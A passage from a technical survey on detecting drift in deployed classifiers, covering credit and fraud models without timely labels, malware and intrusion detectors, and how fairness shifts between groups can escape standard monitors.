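which gives a π of about 10%. The same applicants imply a default rate of 5.1% or 10%, depending on an assumption that no test on the inputs can check. For the larger shift to 80% short histories, the two answers would be 6.8% and 100%. The lender could dismiss the second as absurd, but it has no such help in choosing between 5.1% and 10%.

Even if the lender makes the right assumption, the estimate may be too imprecise to be useful. With 1,000 applicants, the share with short histories has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which produces a standard error of five points in the estimated default rate. The lender would learn only that the rate is probably between zero and 20%.

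Researchers have tried different assumptions about how the data shift. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) looks for a change as the data arrive but considers only label shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows both covariates and labels to change but assumes the shift is "sparse", meaning it directly involves only a few features. Such assumptions are sometimes reasonable, as when a lender that has just advertised to students expects covariate shift. But fraudsters have a reason to break whatever assumption a bank relies on.

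### Predicting the model's errors

Another approach is to train a second model to predict where the first will be wrong. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan used this approach to adapt the Podkopaev–Ramdas alarm for rising errors to data without labels (*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, 2024).

They train the second model on labelled data and use it to flag cases predicted to have large errors. They use further labelled data to set the cut-off so that only a small share of flagged cases, for example 20%, have small errors. After deployment, they apply the same alarm rule as before, but use the share of cases flagged in place of the true share of large errors.

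The second model can be useful even if it predicts errors poorly. In experiments on four datasets, including one on home-equity credit, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but flagged between 40% and 90% of the cases with large errors. After the shift, the share of wrongly flagged cases was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

The shifts in these experiments favoured the method. Amoukou and colleagues removed some types of cases from the training data, such as 80% of those above the median of one feature, and then gradually brought them back. The model made mistakes because the inputs were unfamiliar, while P(Y|X) stayed the same. The test's guarantee covers only false alarms, not detection, and holds only if cases with small errors aren't flagged more often than before. If only P(Y|X) changes, the second model flags the same share of cases and there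 is no alarm, however many errors the first model makes.

Sethi and colleagues tested a similar idea, which they call PRODEM, on real card data from Mastercard. They trained a fraud model on two months of data and a neural network on the third month to predict the fraud model's errors, then followed both for six more months. In the payment dataset, 66% of the errors that PRODEM predicted were real, and it found 64% of all errors. The best alternative, which used the uncertainty of the fraud model's scores, reached 51% and 48%. PRODEM raised an alarm in the fourth month of the test, one month before the best alternative. False positives eventually rose by 201%, compared with PRODEM's estimate of 170%. Its estimates were less accurate for the share of fraud value that the fraud model caught, which fell by 56% in one dataset (PRODEM estimated 34%) and by 32% in the other (PRODEM estimated 51%).

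These results from real drift are encouraging, but one month's lead on two datasets is limited evidence. The timing is also a practical problem, because PRODEM learns from the third month's labels. If those take up to six months to arrive, they are complete only when the test is over. The published formula for the share of fraud value caught also divides by the true value of all frauds, which is unknown during the delay. This may be a notation error, but the bank can't compute the estimate without a replacement for that number.

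### Seven proxies and one test

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a single-author preprint from April 2026, examines how much a bank can still trust its evidence about a model while it waits for outcomes. It proposes seven proxies for the missing labels: changes in the scores, changes in the features, the model's uncertainty, disagreement between models, operational signals such as complaints and manual reviews, projections from early outcomes, and approximate labels from other sources such as fixed fraud rules.

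The preprint combines the evidence into a score between 0 and 1:

$$S = A\,(0.2\,C + 0.3\,F + 0.3\,R + 0.2\,P)$$

C is the share of decisions with known outcomes, F the freshness of the latest labels, R the model's reliability and P the similarity between current and reference data. The adjustment A lowers the total when C or R is too low. Proxies replace only R and P, because the bank can calculate C and F from its records.

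The test used 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, from a public dataset covering 182 days. A simple model trained on the first 30 days scored the payments in the five monitoring windows that followed. The preprint compares the proxy-based score with one calculated from the true labels, first without added drift and then with three artificial changes. The third change is the test from the first section, which relabels more and more frauds as genuine and leaves the inputs unchanged. The table shows both scores in the final window.

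| Change | Score from proxies | Score from true labels | Windows with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.294 | 0.167 | – |
| Noise in three features | 0.105 | 0.121 | 5 of 5 |
| Noise and altered labels | 0.159 | 0.037 | 5 of 5 |
| Altered labels only | 0.294 | 0.008 | 0 of 5 |

The detections in the other two tests are little evidence of how well smaller, more realistic shifts would be detected, because any input monitor would have caught the noise. It raised the feature PSI to between 12.9 and 15.1, more than 50 times the usual limit of 0.25. Values that high suggest that some bins were almost empty in one of the samples, perhaps because the noise turned features with only a few possible values into continuous ones.

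The formula also largely explains why the scores fall without added drift. Freshness is assumed to decline by about 2% a day, so the score falls whatever happens to the model. The preprint suggests checking true outcomes at least every 30 days, but this interval depends on the assumed rate, and the preprint notes that other domains may need a different one. It also notes that half of the weight in S goes to C and F, which are identical in both scores and make the proxies look more accurate than they are.

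The test covers only the three proxies that use no outcomes. Complaints and early fraud reports would have been more interesting to test, because they contain some information about Y and so could respond to a change in P(Y|X). For example, a rise in complaints about declined payments may be the only evidence a bank gets that it is declining the wrong ones.

### Paying for outcomes

An operator can also request labels. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a method that estimates performance without labels as the data gradually change, but the estimate's error can grow in proportion to the time since the last labels. When the estimate becomes too uncertain, the method therefore selects for labeling the cases that contribute most to the uncertainty.

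Checking payments at random avoids selective labels, but it takes a lot of investigators' time and finds very little fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected investigators to ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine, because each check would take time away from a likely fraud. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, 100 random checks a day find one fraud every five days on average, so collecting 30 takes about five months.

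A lender that wants to know whether the applicants it declines would repay has to lend to some of them. If it approves 1,000 of them at random and 20% default, it loses money on 200 loans, and it still has to wait a year for the results.

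## Drift detection for malware and intrusion classifiers

An analyst can determine the true label of most files by inspecting them, so a security company does not have to wait a year for labels, as a lender does. But it has far more files than its analysts can inspect. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products, processes about 1.8 million samples a day. By an older estimate, an average company can review about 80. Batch tests and error-rate detectors can show that something has changed but not which files to inspect, so much of the research on drift in security examines files one at a time.

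### Testing on the future

Malware researchers long underestimated drift because many of them mixed apps from several years and split them at random for training and testing. If a malware family first appeared in 2016, some of its members landed in the training set and made those in the test set easy to recognise. Researchers could even train a classifier on apps from 2016 and test it on apps from 2014, although a deployed classifier never has access to future malware.

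The first version of *TESSERACT*, from 2018, calls this mistake temporal bias. It re-examined three published classifiers using 129,000 Android apps spanning more than three years, and found that temporal bias, like the unrealistic malware proportions mentioned earlier, commonly inflates reported results.

Most of these results are F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags):

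$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of malicious apps caught, FP the number of harmless apps flagged, and FN the number of malicious apps missed. The formula does not count harmless apps that the classifier lets through.

A single F1 score cannot describe a classifier that is getting worse, so *TESSERACT* introduced a metric called area under time (AUT). The tester measures F1 in each of N successive periods and takes the average height of the line that joins the scores:

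$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{F_1(k)+F_1(k+1)}{2}$$

For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the two segments have average heights of 0.85 and 0.70, so AUT is 0.775. A classifier that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.9 would have the same AUT. An operator deciding whether to retrain should therefore also look at the latest score. However, the extended version of *TESSERACT* found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even when operators keep retraining them.

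### Twelve years of Android apps

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) provides the longest record of this decay so far. It covers 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015 for lack of data. About 37% are malware, and they include members of 1,380 families, which are groups of malicious programs with similar behaviour. *LAMDA* counts an app as malware if at least four antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it, and as harmless if none did. It excludes apps with one to three detections, which are probably the hardest to classify, so a deployed classifier would face a harder task than this one.

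They trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, and held out the last month of each year to test them on apps from the same period. The table gives the results for LightGBM, a decision-tree method, which did best on that first test.

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
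| 2018–25 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Over time, the classifier came to miss most malware but flagged fewer harmless apps. Haque and colleagues think this is because harmless apps behave more consistently over the years. An operator who relied on complaints about wrongly blocked apps would have thought the classifier was improving.

Scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022 and fell again from 2023 to 2024. The F1 score of 59.5% for 2016–17 has a standard deviation of 28 points. If most of that spread comes from the difference between the two years, F1 was above 80% in 2016 and a little above 30% in 2017. An operator who retrained every two years could have been relying on a badly degraded classifier before the next retraining.

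Part of the loss comes from the cut-off. The AUC, which measures only how well the classifier ranks apps, fell from nearly 1 to 0.74 in 2016–17, then rose to 0.78 in 2018–25 even though F1 fell further. Since the classifier also flagged fewer harmless apps than at the start, an operator could have lowered the cut-off and caught more malware without exceeding the original false positive rate. The operator would have needed recent labels to choose the new cut-off.

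The starting score is somewhat inflated because Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. With the 10% malware share that *TESSERACT* uses, the error rates in the first row would give an F1 of about 88%. They also chose the features from apps of all years, which is a mild form of temporal bias. The effect is probably small, since a classifier can't learn from a feature that never occurs in its training data.

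The pace of decay depends on the dataset. On API Graph, an older collection, the same method trained on apps from 2012 scored 86% on apps from 2013, 67% on those from 2014 and 68% on those from 2015 to 2018.

All these results rely on static features, such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses in its code, which software can extract without running the app. Malware authors can alter many of these without changing what the program does, so features that describe its behaviour might stay useful for longer. Kamol and colleagues tested this on 858,859 apps from the same years. For each app they collected static features, a record of its behaviour in a sandbox, and a graph of which functions call which. The table gives F1 for LightGBM as the gap between training and testing grows.

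| Features | Same period | Later | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 91.6% | 40.3% | 35.7% |
| Sandbox behaviour | 85.2% | 34.7% | 25.3% |
| Call graph | 91.5% | 32.6% | 29.8% |
| Best combination | 92.6% | 39.7% | 47.9% |

Features from sandbox behaviour did worst in the long run. The latest apps were the only ones on which the best combination of features was clearly ahead of static features alone, and even that result is optimistic because Kamol and colleagues report the best way of combining the features for each classifier and period, which an operator could not have known in advance. The scores also vary by 20 to 30 points within the later periods. Their dataset leaves out any app for which one of the three kinds of analysis failed, over 40% of the original 1.5 million. Some malware is designed to resist analysis, so the missing apps may well be harder to detect than the rest.

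### Rejecting single predictions

When a classifier ages, its operator can still decline to act on its least reliable predictions. Transcend (Jordaney and colleagues, 2017) checks each prediction and rejects it if the file is too unlike the known examples of its predicted class. The file then goes into quarantine for an analyst. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) explains why the method works and introduces faster versions, called Transcendent.

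The method starts with a nonconformity score α, which is higher the more unusual a file is for a given class. Almost any classifier can supply one. In a random forest, where many decision trees vote, the score can be the share of trees that disagree with the final classification. In a linear classifier, it can be based on how close the file is to the boundary between the classes.

A score on its own means little, so the method compares it with the scores S of calibration samples, which are labelled files of the predicted class:

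$$p = \frac{\left|\{\alpha \in S : \alpha \ge \alpha_{\text{new}}\}\right|}{|S|}$$

Suppose the classifier labels a new app harmless and the operator has 200 harmless calibration apps. If 6 of them are at least as unusual as the new app, p is 6/200, or 0.03. If the threshold for harmless apps is 0.05, the operator rejects the prediction because p is below it.

This catches cases that the classifier's own probabilities miss. A classifier that knows two classes has to divide 100% between them, so it may give a strange file a 95% probability of being harmless just because the file looks even less like known malware. The p-values do not have to add up to 1. In the example, the app's p-value might be 0.03 for harmless apps and 0.01 for malware, so the app fits neither class. Barbero and colleagues call the p-value of the predicted class, here 0.03, the prediction's credibility. Its confidence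 is 1 minus the highest p-value of any other class, here 0.99. Low credibility is the sign of drift, even when confidence is high.

The operator chooses a separate threshold for each class by trying many combinations on labelled data. Barbero and colleagues looked for the combination that gave the highest F1 on the predictions they kept while rejecting fewer than 15% of all predictions. Trying ten thousand random combinations worked about as well as a systematic search through 1.3 million.

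The original Transcend was too slow for large collections. To score each training file fairly, it retrains the classifier on all the other files. Barbero and colleagues estimated that doing this for every file in their data would take 1.9 years of computing time, although training the classifier once takes only about ten minutes. An approximate version removes a tenth of the files at a time, so it retrains only ten times.

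The inductive version sets aside one part of the training data for calibration and trains once on the rest. It is the fastest, but the result depends on which files end up in the calibration set. The cross-conformal version divides the data into ten parts and uses each part as the calibration set for a classifier trained on the other nine. It accepts a prediction only if more than half of the ten classifiers accept it. An operator can make it stricter by requiring more votes.

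Barbero and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from each month from 2015 to 2018. The dataset has about 233,000 harmless and 26,000 malicious apps. The table gives the AUT of the F1 scores.

| Version | Computing time | No rejection | Kept predictions | Rejected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 46 hours | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Inductive | 12 hours | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
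| Cross-conformal | 37 hours | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

Thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities scored only 0.39 to 0.53 on the kept predictions, so the p-values clearly help. When the operator also sets thresholds for confidence, the inductive version's score rises from 0.76 to 0.89.

The zeros in the last column show that the classifier would have missed all the malware among the rejected apps. They do not show that it would have got every rejected app wrong, as Barbero and colleagues conclude, because F1 ignores harmless apps that are correctly classified. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious. It catches 40 and calls everything else harmless. The operator rejects 150 of its predictions, which cover the 60 malicious apps it missed and 90 harmless ones. F1 is zero for the rejected predictions, although 90 of the 150 were correct. F1 is 1 for the kept predictions,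 although the classifier alone catches only 40% of the malware. The high scores for kept predictions therefore describe a system in which analysts deal with the rejected apps.

Transcendent's results are more realistic than those for the original Transcend. Jordaney and colleagues had simulated drift by training on one collection of apps and testing on another, but Barbero and colleagues found that malware differed far more between those collections than it does between successive years. Transcendent also did well on malicious Windows programs, where its rejection rate rose when a wave of unfamiliar malware arrived in the sixth month. On PDF files, which had hardly changed, the classifier's probabilities worked almost as well as Transcendent.

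An operator can also use the rejection rate as an input monitor. If new apps resemble the calibration apps, a threshold of 0.05 rejects about 5% of predictions for that class. A rise to 15% therefore shows that the apps have changed, and the operator can see this before any analyst has labelled them. Like any input monitor, the rejection rate misses a change in P(Y|X) alone.

### Distances to known families

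The quality of these rejections depends on the nonconformity score. A natural choice is the distance between a file and the known examples, but distances become less informative when files have thousands of features. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses labelled examples to train a neural network that gives a better distance. It addresses a related task, in which a classifier assigns malware to known families and the operator wants to find files from new ones.

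CADE uses an autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, compresses a file's features into a short list of numbers (from 1,340 to 7 in one experiment), and its second half reconstructs the features from that list. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-y)\,d^2 + y\,\max(0,\,m-d)^2\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term makes the training contrastive, meaning that the network learns from pairs of files. Here d is the distance between the two compressed files, and y is 0 if they belong to the same family and 1 otherwise. A pair from the same family adds more to the loss the farther apart the files are, while a pair from different families adds to it only if the files are closer than a margin m. With m = 10, a pair at a distance of 4 adds 16 if the files belong to the same family and 36 if they do not. After training,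 each family forms a tight cluster.

A file that is far from every cluster probably belongs to a new family, but "far" depends on how spread out each cluster is. CADE measures the spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD). Suppose the five known members of a family lie 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 from its centre. The median distance is 1.0, the deviations from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and their median is 0.2. Multiplying by 1.48, the usual constant, gives a MAD of about 0.30. CADE then computes

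$$A = \frac{|d - \text{median distance}|}{\text{MAD}}$$

for each family and flags the file if even the smallest A exceeds 3.5. A file at a distance of 2.5 from this centre has an A of about 5, and one at 1.9 has an A of about 3. Medians are a sensible choice here because a few odd members hardly affect them, although they become unreliable for very small families. Analysts inspect the flagged files in order of distance, starting with the furthest.

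CADE also identifies the features that make a flagged file unusual. It searches for a small set of features to replace with values from the known file closest to the centre of the nearest family, so that the flagged file moves as close to that centre as possible. For FakeDoc, one of the Android malware families in the tests, these replacements reduced the average distance from 5.4 to 0.07. A standard method, which looks for changes that would move the file across the decision boundary, reduced it only to 4.0. The comparison favours CADE because CADE optimises the distance used to measure success. A short list of features is still more useful to an analyst than a bare alert, since it may show that an app stands out because of the permissions it requests or the servers it contacts.

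Yang and colleagues tested CADE's detection by removing one family at a time from the training data and checking whether CADE flagged its members. They used eight Android malware families and three types of network attack. The table compares CADE with Transcend and an ordinary autoencoder. Effort is the number of files or connections an analyst inspects, divided by the number that really belong to the new class.

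| Method | F1, Android | Effort, Android | F1, network | Effort, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADE | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Transcend | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.72 | 1.48 | 0.74 | 1.74 |

Transcend's average recall on the network attacks was 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is consistent with finding two of the three attacks and missing the third completely. But the comparison covers only one nonconformity score for Transcend, based on the classifier's probabilities, and others might do better.

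New families were also far more common in this experiment than they would be in practice. In the Android tests, the new family made up at least about a sixth of the test files. Suppose a detector flags 96% of files from new families and 1% of all others. If a sixth of files come from new families, 95% of its alerts are correct, but if only one file in 1,000 does, about 9% of its alerts are correct.

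In its worst case, CADE had a precision of 82% by the time it had found every member of the new family. Most of the false alarms were new variants of two known families with few early examples in the training data, and an analyst might want to inspect those anyway. In a more varied test on a security company's collection, CADE trained on 10 families of Windows malware and reached an F1 of 0.95 on 160 unseen families.

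CADE learns its distances separately from the classifier it monitors. As a result, it is more likely to flag a file that is far from every known family but easy to classify than a file that is close to a known family but misclassified. Reviewing the misclassified file would be a better use of an analyst's time.

### When normal behaviour changes

Intrusion detectors monitor network traffic, system logs or logins for signs of an attack. Many are anomaly detectors, which learn only from normal activity and flag whatever deviates from it. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* that such a detector becomes outdated when normal activity changes, not when attackers change their methods, because it never learned the old methods. Normal activity can change when, for example, a company installs new devices or updates its software. In Android malware detection,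 by contrast, it was the malicious apps that became hard to recognise, while harmless ones stayed recognisable.

Transcend and CADE add little to an anomaly detector. They flag inputs that differ from the training data, but the detector already flags those as possible attacks. Neither can distinguish an attack from a harmless change, such as a new printer, so someone has to investigate.

CADE's high score on network attacks does not contradict this, because Yang and colleagues took all their harmless traffic from a single day, so normal activity had no time to change. Han and colleagues make a similar objection to other studies that used data from only a few days.

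Their own method, OWAD, looks for changes in the whole distribution of the detector's scores. A detector may give nearly all activity a normality score between 0.90 and 0.99, which makes differences hard to interpret. OWAD therefore first replaces each score with the share of known normal cases that score lower. If 40% of them score below 0.95, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.40. This step needs no examples of attacks.

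OWAD then bins the old and new scores and compares them with a permutation test that uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Since this step uses no labels, it cannot show whether a change comes from new normal activity or from attacks.

If the test finds a change, OWAD selects cases for an analyst to label. It tries to reproduce the new distribution of scores from as many old cases and as few new ones as possible, because analysts have already confirmed that the old ones are normal. In a small example from Han and colleagues with five old cases and five new ones, three old cases and two new ones are enough to reproduce the new distribution, so the analyst labels two cases instead of five. The two old cases that OWAD leaves out show which activity is no longer typical.

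The last step updates the detector with the selected cases, minus any that turned out to be attacks. A neural network that trains only on new cases tends to lose what it learned before. OWAD therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda_3 \sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i^{*}-\theta_i)^2$$

Here θ is a network parameter before the update and θ* is the same parameter afterwards. Ω is large for parameters that matter for old but still typical cases, so the update changes them little. Parameters that matter only for outdated activity can change freely.

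Han and colleagues tested OWAD on much longer records than earlier work had used, including 214 days of logs from a supercomputer and ten years of network traffic from Kyoto University. They report that detectors updated with OWAD performed better than those updated with other methods, including versions of CADE and Transcendent adapted to this task, and needed fewer labels. The Kyoto traffic comes from honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attackers, so normal traffic there may differ a good deal from normal traffic in an office. An early trial on the control system of an electric power company is closer to ordinary use.

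### Eighty labels a day

Methods that send files to analysts are only useful if the analysts can keep up. Transcendent's 15% limit on rejections corresponded to about 20 apps a day in Barbero and colleagues' dataset, and the actual average was 26. Both are well below the 80 a day that an average company can review, but the dataset contains only about 140 apps a day. At 15%, an app store that receives 10,000 apps a day would have to inspect 1,500, almost 19 times the average company's capacity. Rejection rates also rise as a classifier ages, so the workload is heaviest when the operator most needs the labels for retraining.

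Some rejected cases can first go through a check that takes less effort. Barbero and colleagues suggest this for classifiers that detect fake user accounts. If the classifier's verdict is reliable, the account's owner has to prove their identity. Otherwise, the owner only has to solve a simple puzzle at the next login.

Rejections also affect people outside the company. A developer whose harmless app is quarantined may lose days of sales, and the usual thresholds do not control which developers this happens to. Suppose an operator has 1,000 harmless calibration apps, 50 of them from small developers who use an unusual programming tool, and sets the threshold at 0.05. If those 50 apps have the highest nonconformity scores, the operator will reject nearly every harmless app made with that tool and almost none of the others. The overall rate will still be about 5%, as intended, so the operator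 would notice this only by counting rejections by kind of developer.

Some systems use their own predictions as labels instead of labels from analysts. Barbero and colleagues tested one, DroidEvolver, on two years of apps. Its performance was mediocre but stable until the last four months, when it trained on more and more of its own mistakes and could not recover.

*SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) is instead designed to get more out of a small number of correct labels. It starts from a collection in which only some files have labels. It pairs each unlabelled file with a similar labelled one and trains the classifier to represent the two in the same way. When a new month's files arrive without labels, SEED measures how far each one is from the patterns in earlier data and sends the most uncertain files to an analyst, up to a fixed budget. It then trains on the new month in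 the same way, mixing in stored older files so that the classifier does not forget them.

Amalapuram and colleagues compared SEED with HCL, which, like CADE, learns from pairs of labelled files. The table gives the AUT of a measure that averages precision over all possible cut-offs. "Partial" means only some of the original training files had labels.

| Dataset | HCL, all labels | HCL, partial labels | SEED, partial labels |
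|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware (BODMAS) | 0.795 | 0.613 | 0.810 |
| Android malware (AndroZoo) | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.855 |

SEED with partial labels nearly matched HCL with all labels on the Android data and slightly exceeded it on the Windows data. When a fifth of the original files had labels, SEED outperformed HCL by an average of 40% on the Windows data and 14% on the Android data across different budgets. On a third dataset, API Graph, the two methods performed about equally. Amalapuram and colleagues explain that HCL depends on a clear structure of malware families, which the Windows data may lack.

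Early labels are sometimes wrong, so SEED waits a fixed time before adding newly labelled files to the store it uses for later training. The delay leaves time for labels to be corrected, but SEED learns about the newest malware more slowly.

Labeling the files a classifier is least sure about helps to improve it but, like investigators' checks on card payments, does not reveal its true miss rate. To estimate that rate, an operator has to use part of the labeling budget on files chosen at random.

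### Drift with a purpose

Malware authors earn money only if their programs get past the classifier. Barbero and colleagues attribute drift in malware to this profit motive. Their results support this explanation, because the share of malware that Transcendent rejected moved closely with the classifier's performance, while the share of harmless apps it rejected stayed fairly stable.

This kind of drift depends on the defence itself, because improving a malware classifier gives malware authors a reason to change their methods again. Past drift is therefore a weak guide to future drift, and a threshold that worked on last year's files may fail on this year's.

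Deliberate evasion also weakens every monitor that looks only for unusual inputs, because an adversary can keep inputs looking ordinary so that a harmful change in P(Y|X) produces no alert. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) observes that most research on drift detection assumes unplanned changes.

Better features can make this harder for the adversary. Barbero and colleagues note that a torch app that asks for access to the phone's contacts is suspicious, while a messaging app that does the same is not. A classifier that records only the permission cannot tell these cases apart, but one that also records the app's purpose can. Kuppa and Le-Khac instead compare new inputs with known classes, both one by one and as a group. They report that their detector withstood deliberate manipulation on two security datasets. But it still relies on the recorded features, so a malicious file with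 the same recorded features as a harmless app gets the same p-value and the same distance to the nearest family. The operator will discover the file only through a closer inspection or from the damage it does.

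## Why an ethical change can leave these monitors unmoved

If an ethical shift doesn't change a monitor's statistic, no alert threshold will produce a useful alert. Input monitors miss a change in P(Y|X) alone for the same reason, but performance monitors can also miss ethical shifts, even when every label is correct and arrives on time.

### Same data, same alarm rate

Let D be the data a monitor receives in a month, T(D) the number it computes and τ the limit. Now take two situations, one acceptable under the standard and one unacceptable, in which T(D) has the same distribution. For any limit,

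$$P(T(D) > \tau \mid \text{acceptable}) = P(T(D) > \tau \mid \text{unacceptable})$$

The left side is the false alarm rate and the right side is the detection rate. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5% of normal months will therefore also raise an alarm in 5% of the unacceptable months, by chance. Lowering the alarm limit raises both rates by the same amount.

If the distribution of the data D differs between the two situations but the chosen statistic doesn't reflect the difference, the operator can switch to one that does. If D has the same distribution in both, no statistic computed from D can distinguish them, and the operator has to collect additional data, such as the group each applicant belongs to.

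### Two groups of 5,000 applicants

A hypothetical lender receives 5,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and 4,000 applicants in each group would repay. Under the lender's stated rule, the false-decline rate, which is the share of applicants who would repay but are declined, may differ between the groups by at most five percentage points. The lender then retrains its model and applies it to the same kind of applicants.

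| | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, declined | 400 | 400 | 100 | 700 |
| Would default, approved | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| False-decline rate | 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 17.5% |

The model makes 1,200 errors in 10,000 decisions both before and after the change, so the error rate stays at 12%. The overall approval rate stays at 76%. But a creditworthy applicant from group B is now seven times as likely to be turned down as one from group A. With groups of equal size, the overall false-decline rate is the average of the two groups' rates, so any two rates that add up to 20% give the same overall rate of 10%.

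More sophisticated monitors can also miss an ethical change. Suppose the new model swaps the old scores of 300 creditworthy applicants in group A with those of 300 creditworthy applicants in group B and leaves all other scores alone. The distribution of scores stays the same both for people who would repay and for people who would default. PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic are therefore zero, and the Gini coefficient, the calibration and any accuracy estimate based on the scores don't change. A method like TRIPODD, which analyzes errors together with features, might detect the swap if some feature differs between the groups, but the operator would still have to work out what that feature represents.

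The lender could not calculate the false-decline rates anyway, because of selective labels. It would see that 5.3% of its approved borrowers default, the same share as before. If it looked at each group separately, it would find a default rate of 4.9% in group A and 5.7% in group B, and might conclude that it is too lenient with group B.

A fairness test may also miss the change. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a sign of discrimination. Here the ratio is 70/82, or about 0.85, which passes. Even if all 800 wrong declines fell on group B, the approval rates would be 84% and 68%, and the ratio of 0.81 would still pass. An operator who monitored the ratio for any change would notice the fall from 1.00, but an alert set to fire below 0.8 would not go off.

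So the lender has to decide what it means by fair before it can choose a statistic, and the law gives only limited help with this. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) describes a tension between the two main theories behind US antidiscrimination law. Under anticlassification, it is wrong to treat people differently because of their group, while under antisubordination, the wrong lies in practices that keep a disadvantaged group down. A lender that set a separate cut-off for group B to even out the false declines would satisfy antisubordination but go against anticlassification.

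### The model, the people or the rule

Retraining is the most obvious cause of such a shift, and *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* measures its effects in a simulated fraud model. In each batch of 1,000 payments, 30% come from a segment that stands in for a protected characteristic and is unrelated to fraud. After retraining, the model treats belonging to this segment as a sign of fraud, and the operator adjusts the cut-off to keep the share of declined payments at 12.5%. The false-decline rate rises from 11% to 25% in the segment and falls from 11% to 5% for everyone else. The average fraud loss per payment rises only from 0.023 to 0.024, where a missed fraud counts as a loss of 1. Neither the decline rate nor the fraud loss triggers an alarm in the 200 batches after the change.

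A new model can also make the same decisions on different grounds. If postcode and payment history divide a lender's applicants in the same way, a model that uses one can replace a model that uses the other without changing any decision. Under a rule against lending by postcode, this is an ethical change, but someone would have to examine the model to find it, because even the error rates for each group would stay the same.

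The applicants can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose most of the creditworthy applicants a lender declines have short credit histories. At first, these applicants are students from both groups. A few years later, most are recent immigrants from group B, with the same recorded attributes and repayment behaviour. The right half of the table could then describe an unchanged model. If G is the applicant's group, P(G|X,Y) has changed but P(X,Y) has not, so there has been no drift by the definition used here. A monitor without G cannot detect this change, no matter how many labels it has.

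Finally, the rule can change, as it did in 2026 when the United States changed Regulation B, which prohibits discrimination in lending. Even complete data on every applicant's group, score and outcome would look the same the day before the change and the day after.

### Locked accounts

Security filters can shift harm between groups in the same way. In a hypothetical example, an email provider checks 100,000 harmless accounts and 500 spammers' accounts each week. Its filter locks 400 of the spammers' accounts and mistakenly locks 200 harmless ones. A tenth of the harmless users, most of them in one country, connect through a mobile network on which many phones share an address. The filter wrongly locks out 20 of these users and 180 of the others, or 0.2% of each group.

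Spammers then start using the same network, and the provider retrains its filter. The new filter wrongly locks 110 accounts on the network and 90 elsewhere, so the wrongful lockout rates are now 1.1% and 0.1%. It still catches 400 spammers and makes 200 wrongful lockouts in total. The inputs hardly change because there are so few spammers. If the number of spammers on the network rose from 50 to 250, the network's share of all accounts would rise from 10.0% to 10.2%.

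The provider learns about wrongful lockouts mainly from appeals. Suppose 80% of wrongly locked-out users elsewhere appeal successfully, but only 30% of those on the network do, perhaps because the form is not in their language. Known mistakes then fall from 150 to 105, which a performance monitor would record as a 30% improvement.

This provider could have counted lockouts by network, since the network is one of the filter's inputs. If the lockouts had moved to users with a disability, for example, and the provider had no record of who had that disability, it could not have counted them by group.

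### When accuracy rewards the unfair model

Some unfairness involves no shift because the labels contain it from the start. If a developer uses prejudiced past decisions as examples of correct ones, the model will learn the prejudice. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes an admissions program at St George's Hospital that agreed with staff decisions 90% to 95% of the time. This made the program very accurate when measured against those decisions, but it also meant the program repeated the staff's bias.

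Monitoring a model's errors against such labels can do harm. Suppose human reviewers check 1,000 accounts from each of two groups, A and B, and 100 in each group are really abusive. The reviewers label all the abusive accounts correctly but also label 50 harmless accounts from group B as abusive. The table compares a model that copies the reviewers with one that is right about every account.

| Model | Measured error, A | Measured error, B | Accounts flagged, A | Accounts flagged, B |
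|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the reviewers | 0% | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Always right | 0% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

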